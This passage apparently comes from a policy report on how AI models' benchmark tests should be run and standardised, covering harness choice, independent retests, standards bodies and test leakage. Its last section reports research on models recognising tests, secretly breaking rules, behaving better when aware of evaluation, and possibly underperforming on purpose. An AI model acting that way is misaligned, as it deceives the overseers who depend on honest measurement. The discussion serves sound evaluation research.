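Zhang and colleagues oppose a single standard harness. They argue that any such harness contains design choices that favour some models, and that it rules out improvements developers could make to the harness itself. They ask testers to treat the harness as part of the experiment by either holding it fixed when comparing models or testing each model in several harnesses, and to report which harnesses they used.

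They also argue that harness effects don't cancel out, however many benchmarks a developer reports. If a company's harness adds 5 points on each of ten benchmarks, the average is still 5 points too high. Repeating measurements likewise failed to correct for a laboratory method that reads low.

Disclosure takes little effort, and it lets others repeat the test. But a reader who learns that two scores aren't comparable because they came from different harnesses still can't tell which model is better. Companies may also regard a harness as a trade secret, as Teledyne at first did with the correction formula for its air monitors.

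Testing in several harnesses provides more information than testing in one. Zhang and colleagues tested three models in three harnesses, and the models averaged 59.0% (GPT-5.4), 58.2% (GLM-5.1) and 57.2% (Kimi K2.6). These averages differ by less than 2 points, far less than the gaps between harnesses, which suggests that the experiment couldn't separate the models.

The result still depends on the choice of harnesses. Without the minimal harness, GLM-5.1 ties with GPT-5.4 for first place at 61.0%, but it comes last without the full one. Averaging over benchmarks can also hide a harness's effects. *When Agents Fail* (2026) found that Kimi in Codex, OpenAI's coding harness, did worse than the baseline on one benchmark and better on another, so the two effects could cancel in a combined score. It also found that the OpenCode harness came closest overall to each model's best result. That would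 make OpenCode a reasonable shared harness, though the finding is based on three models.

Running the same tests in three harnesses would also be expensive, about $120,000 at HAL's prices. Hard tests of the newest models cost far more per run, so most academic groups couldn't afford to test them this way.

### The developer's best result and an independent retest

Another arrangement, modelled on the testing of medicines, is for the developer to report its best result from its own set-up and for an independent tester to repeat the test. The US government already does some of this through CAISI, the AI testing centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The government renamed the centre CAISSI in 2026, replacing "AI" with "super intelligence" (SI).

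In May 2026 CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model. Doolpa's *NIST CAISI Evaluation Lands* (2026), a secondary account, reports that CAISI used DeepSeek's recommended settings and found that the model did worse than in DeepSeek's own evaluations. On PortBench, CAISI's private programming benchmark, the model scored 44%, compared with 78% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. CAISI estimated that the model was about eight months behind the leading American models.

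Doolpa concludes that DeepSeek had chosen benchmarks on which the gap was narrower. That is possible, but the same pattern would appear if DeepSeek's model had been trained on more of the public benchmarks, or if CAISI's harness suited it badly. CAISI also chose its benchmarks, and it isn't neutral. Its published remit, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is to assess the systems of American "adversaries" and work to ensure US dominance of international standards. CAISI's finding would be more convincing if a laboratory in a third country reproduced it, which is feasible because DeepSeek releases its models for anyone to run.

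Retesting a closed model requires the company's cooperation, for which CAISI relies on voluntary agreements. According to Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, the White House said on 3 August 2026 that it had finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models, but it disclosed neither the document nor the metrics. Keeping test questions secret protects the test, but if the procedure is secret too, nobody outside can judge whether the result is fair, and a company can't know what it has to pass.

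*Frontier AI Auditing* sets out how private auditors could do the retesting. Its main proposals concern the ways a company might influence the result:

- Auditors would choose the metrics themselves instead of checking the ones the company picked.
- Standard contract terms would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and auditors would disclose their financial ties.
- Staff would have to wait before moving between a developer and an auditor, in either direction.
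- Findings would lapse automatically once an assumption behind them stopped being true, for instance after a major change to the model.

The proposal also calls for auditing the auditors and for paying them in ways that make them less dependent on the companies they examine. California's cannabis laboratories show why that matters. The proposal describes four levels of assurance, but says the top two aren't feasible yet. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company.

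An auditor also has to decide whose test harness to use. Rerunning the developer's set-up checks whether the developer reported honestly, but it repeats any choice that favoured the developer. Using the auditor's harness makes results comparable across models but may miss some of what the tested model can do. A thorough retest needs both, and their results shouldn't be averaged.

### What the standards bodies have published

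Few of the official documents prescribe a test. The closest to a prescribed test is the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), which NIST (2026) launched in July. Organisations give NIST data that they have never released, along with a task to perform on it. Developers submit models, and NIST runs them all on the secret data with the same metrics and scoring, then publishes the scores with their uncertainty. Taking part is voluntary. The programme started with three tests and results from one model, which is too little to show much about the leading models, but NIST hopes to reach hundreds of tests.

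CAISSI has also helped the company Scale AI write DualChem, a fixed set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or harmful purposes. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale ran about 30 models on it. The models answered about half the questions correctly on average, and the best answered about two-thirds. No rule yet requires a developer to use DualChem.

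The other American documents are guidance:

- NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft, AI 800-2, in January 2026. It covers how to choose a benchmark, run it and report the result, and following it is voluntary.
- AI 800-3, which NIST presented in February in *New Report*, is about the statistics of benchmark scores.
- NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft from August, helps organisations design assessments for their own uses. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) contrasts it with "one-size-fits-all tests".
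- NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened comments on a further draft on 24 November. It concerns uplift, meaning how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. Comments close on 22 February.

The most detailed international text comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies in nine countries and the European Union that includes CAISI and the UK's AISI. The network agreed on a list of practices and open questions in February 2026, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). In July it completed its first guidance document, *Best Practice* (2026), for outside evaluators.

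The Network says that graders and scoring criteria should always be the same for every model. Prompts and settings may differ if the aim is to find out what each model can do, because a prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about its ability. This division is sensible and matches the difference between the fixed and open tracks.

To deal with testers who keep adjusting a prompt until the score looks good, the guidance also tells them to split the tasks into separate sets. They should use a few tasks to explore, typically 70–80% to tune prompts and settings, and the remaining 20–30% only once, for the reported score. They should also record every setting they tried and dropped. This would prevent much of the selection effect calculated earlier, because a prompt's good luck on the tuning tasks doesn't carry over to the final ones.

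The split makes the score less precise. On a 500-task benchmark, the score of a model that solves 60% of tasks has a standard error of about 2 points. If the tester reports results on only a quarter of the tasks, the standard error rises to more than 4 points, as large as the gap between many leading models. The Network treats the percentages as a rule of thumb, and a tester with thousands of tasks could tune on a much smaller share.

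The guidance leaves a large gap by not covering tests in which a model uses tools over many steps, and so it omits harness design. It refers evaluators to NIST's draft and to METR, among others. It also excludes studies of human uplift and tests of how a model tends to behave.

The joint standards of ISO and IEC, two international bodies, mostly cover matters other than test methods. ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) sets out how an organisation should manage its AI work, so a company can be certified without running any particular benchmark. ISO/IEC TS 4213, a technical specification from 2022, is closer to a test method. It describes how to measure the performance of systems that sort things into categories, such as spam filters, but doesn't supply the tasks to test them on.

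A joint committee of the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC is writing standards for the EU's AI Act. The committee missed the European Commission's original deadline of spring 2025. Its work mainly concerns high-risk uses such as recruitment, so the finished standards may not cover how to test whether a general-purpose model can help with weapons or hacking.

### When the shared harness suits a model badly

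OpenAI's complaint about ARC-AGI-3 is the clearest example of the objection that a shared harness can understate the performance of a model built for a different harness. Yao and colleagues provide evidence on the usual size of this effect. They picked the best harness for each model on one set of tasks, then tested those pairs on new tasks. The share of tasks earning full credit was 2.5 to 2.7 percentage points higher than with the single best shared harness. This gain is modest but not trivial, since systems earned full credit on only about a quarter of tasks.

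They also found that models with higher average scores varied less between harnesses (a correlation of −0.76 across ten models, or −0.67 without Qwen3.8-27B, the model that varied most). So the objection may weaken as models improve. Astra is a strong counterexample, since it lost more than 30 points in ARC Prize's standard harness.

A fixed test method suits some purposes better than others. In a public ranking, the method defines the quantity being measured, and buyers can at least compare models tested the same way. For a dangerous ability, the relevant quantity is what a determined attacker could get out of the model, which doesn't depend on the tester's harness. The fixed test then gives only a lower bound on that quantity.

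A regulator could reduce the effect of a standard harness that suits a model badly by prescribing only a minimum test. The developer would have to run the standard harness with a set number of tokens and attempts, could add any better set-up, and would be judged on the highest result. However, the developer would have no reason to try hard on its own set-up, so an independent tester would still need to look for a better one.

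The objection also applies to free choice of harness, since a developer that picks its own can deliberately choose a mismatched one. Under a shared harness, everyone can at least see the mismatch and complain about it, as OpenAI did.

### Public tests leak and age

A public benchmark loses value once its tasks appear in the text that companies use to train models. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a benchmark's tasks and has also memorised the answers to a random tenth of all the tasks. It will score about 64%, and nobody can tell from the score that the extra 4 points came from memorisation.

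SWE-bench Verified shows how quickly this can happen. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using it, saying that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well. OpenAI's audit found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. It also examined the 138 problems that models most often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, about 82 problems or 16% of the benchmark, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. A model could fail many of these by writing correct code in its own way but pass by remembering the original fix, so high scores may partly reflect memory.

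OpenAI had endorsed the harder SWE-bench Pro but withdrew its endorsement in July. A law that adopted the first benchmark in 2025 and switched to SWE-bench Pro in February would have needed another replacement within five months. This is the best evidence for the developers' claim that AI tests go out of date too fast to write into law.

Developers chose SWE-bench Verified freely, and it still leaked and became outdated. Free choice also lets a company keep reporting whichever old benchmarks its model has learned best. Prescription, though, gives companies a stronger motive to train for one particular test, since they all have to take it. A developer can also expose a bad test itself, as OpenAI did without any duty to do so.

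The usual reply is to keep the tasks secret. AITE does this, and so does CAISI with PortBench. Max Fenkell of Scale said DualChem's data was withheld because models "overfit" to widely distributed tests. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities by more than 100 participants from 11 countries, also recommended keeping test materials secure and maintaining them over time to make gaming harder.

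Keeping test tasks secret also has drawbacks. When a tester sends questions to a closed model over the internet, they pass through the developer's servers, so each use of the test can leak a little of it. Testers can avoid this by running the model in their own environment, but the developer may not want to hand over its most valuable software. Outsiders also can't check secret tasks for mistakes. OpenAI could find the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified because the benchmark was public.

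The tester can reduce these costs by renewing the tasks regularly and publishing the old ones, as many examination boards do with past papers. Critics could then look for faulty questions, though only after the results had counted. New tasks may be harder or easier than the old ones, so the tester also has to put both on the same scale. CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation used a method that could help. It fitted results for 35 models on 16 benchmarks with item response theory, a technique from school testing, in which the chance $P$ that a model solves a task depends on the gap between its ability $\theta$ and the task's difficulty $b$:

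$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}$$

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves the task half the time. The tester can estimate the difficulty of new tasks by giving them to models that also took the old ones. This works only if the old tasks haven't leaked, because models that have memorised them look more able than they are, which makes the new tasks look too hard.

Someone has to be responsible for renewing a shared test method. The United States Pharmacopeia could replace its heparin assay because the law made it responsible for doing so, while EPA went 25 years without adding a more sensitive mercury method. The formal standards process may be too slow for AI tests. NIST released its benchmark draft in January, and the Network's guidance in July still referred to the draft version. The formal process could set the rules that rarely change, such as how to count failed runs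 and what to disclose. A named body could then update the tasks, harness and token budget every few months without reopening those rules.

### Models that recognise a test

Secret tasks don't help much if a model can tell from their style that it is being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts and asked which came from tests and which from real use. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Given one test and one real example, it would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time. People scored 0.92. Both Gemini and people did better on transcripts of models using tools than on ordinary conversations.

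Recognising a test matters only if the model then behaves differently. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, found evidence that models can do so. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), further training cut the rate at which OpenAI's o3 secretly broke rules in tests from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test. Secret rule-breaking fell when the researchers made the models more aware of this and rose when they made them less aware. Some of the improvement may therefore come from recognising the test.

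Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 commented on being tested in about 13% of transcripts from its automated safety checks. Anthropic has since replaced that model, and newer ones are probably better at spotting tests. Counting comments also misses any model that notices a test but doesn't mention it. The Network makes this point in its guidance and calls measuring unspoken awareness an open research question. For now, it asks evaluators to report models' comments about being tested and to discuss how awareness of testing might have affected the results.

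The evidence is mostly about behaviour, such as breaking rules. In a test of ability, a model might deliberately do badly, and its developer could then report a low score in good faith. Extra tokens or a better harness wouldn't necessarily reveal the hidden ability.

Letting developers choose their own test methods does not stop models from recognising tests, since a model can recognise a developer's private test too. A fixed official format might be easier to recognise, especially once examples of it have reached the training data. Replacing the tasks with new ones would remove that familiarity but leave other clues, such as tidy instructions or an implausibly convenient secret file.

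The solution for Volkswagen's cars was to measure emissions on the road. The AI equivalent is to build tests from real users' requests and to check what a model does after release. Developers hold most records of this use, and users have a reasonable claim to privacy, so an outside evaluator would need the developer's agreement and a way to read the records without learning who wrote them.
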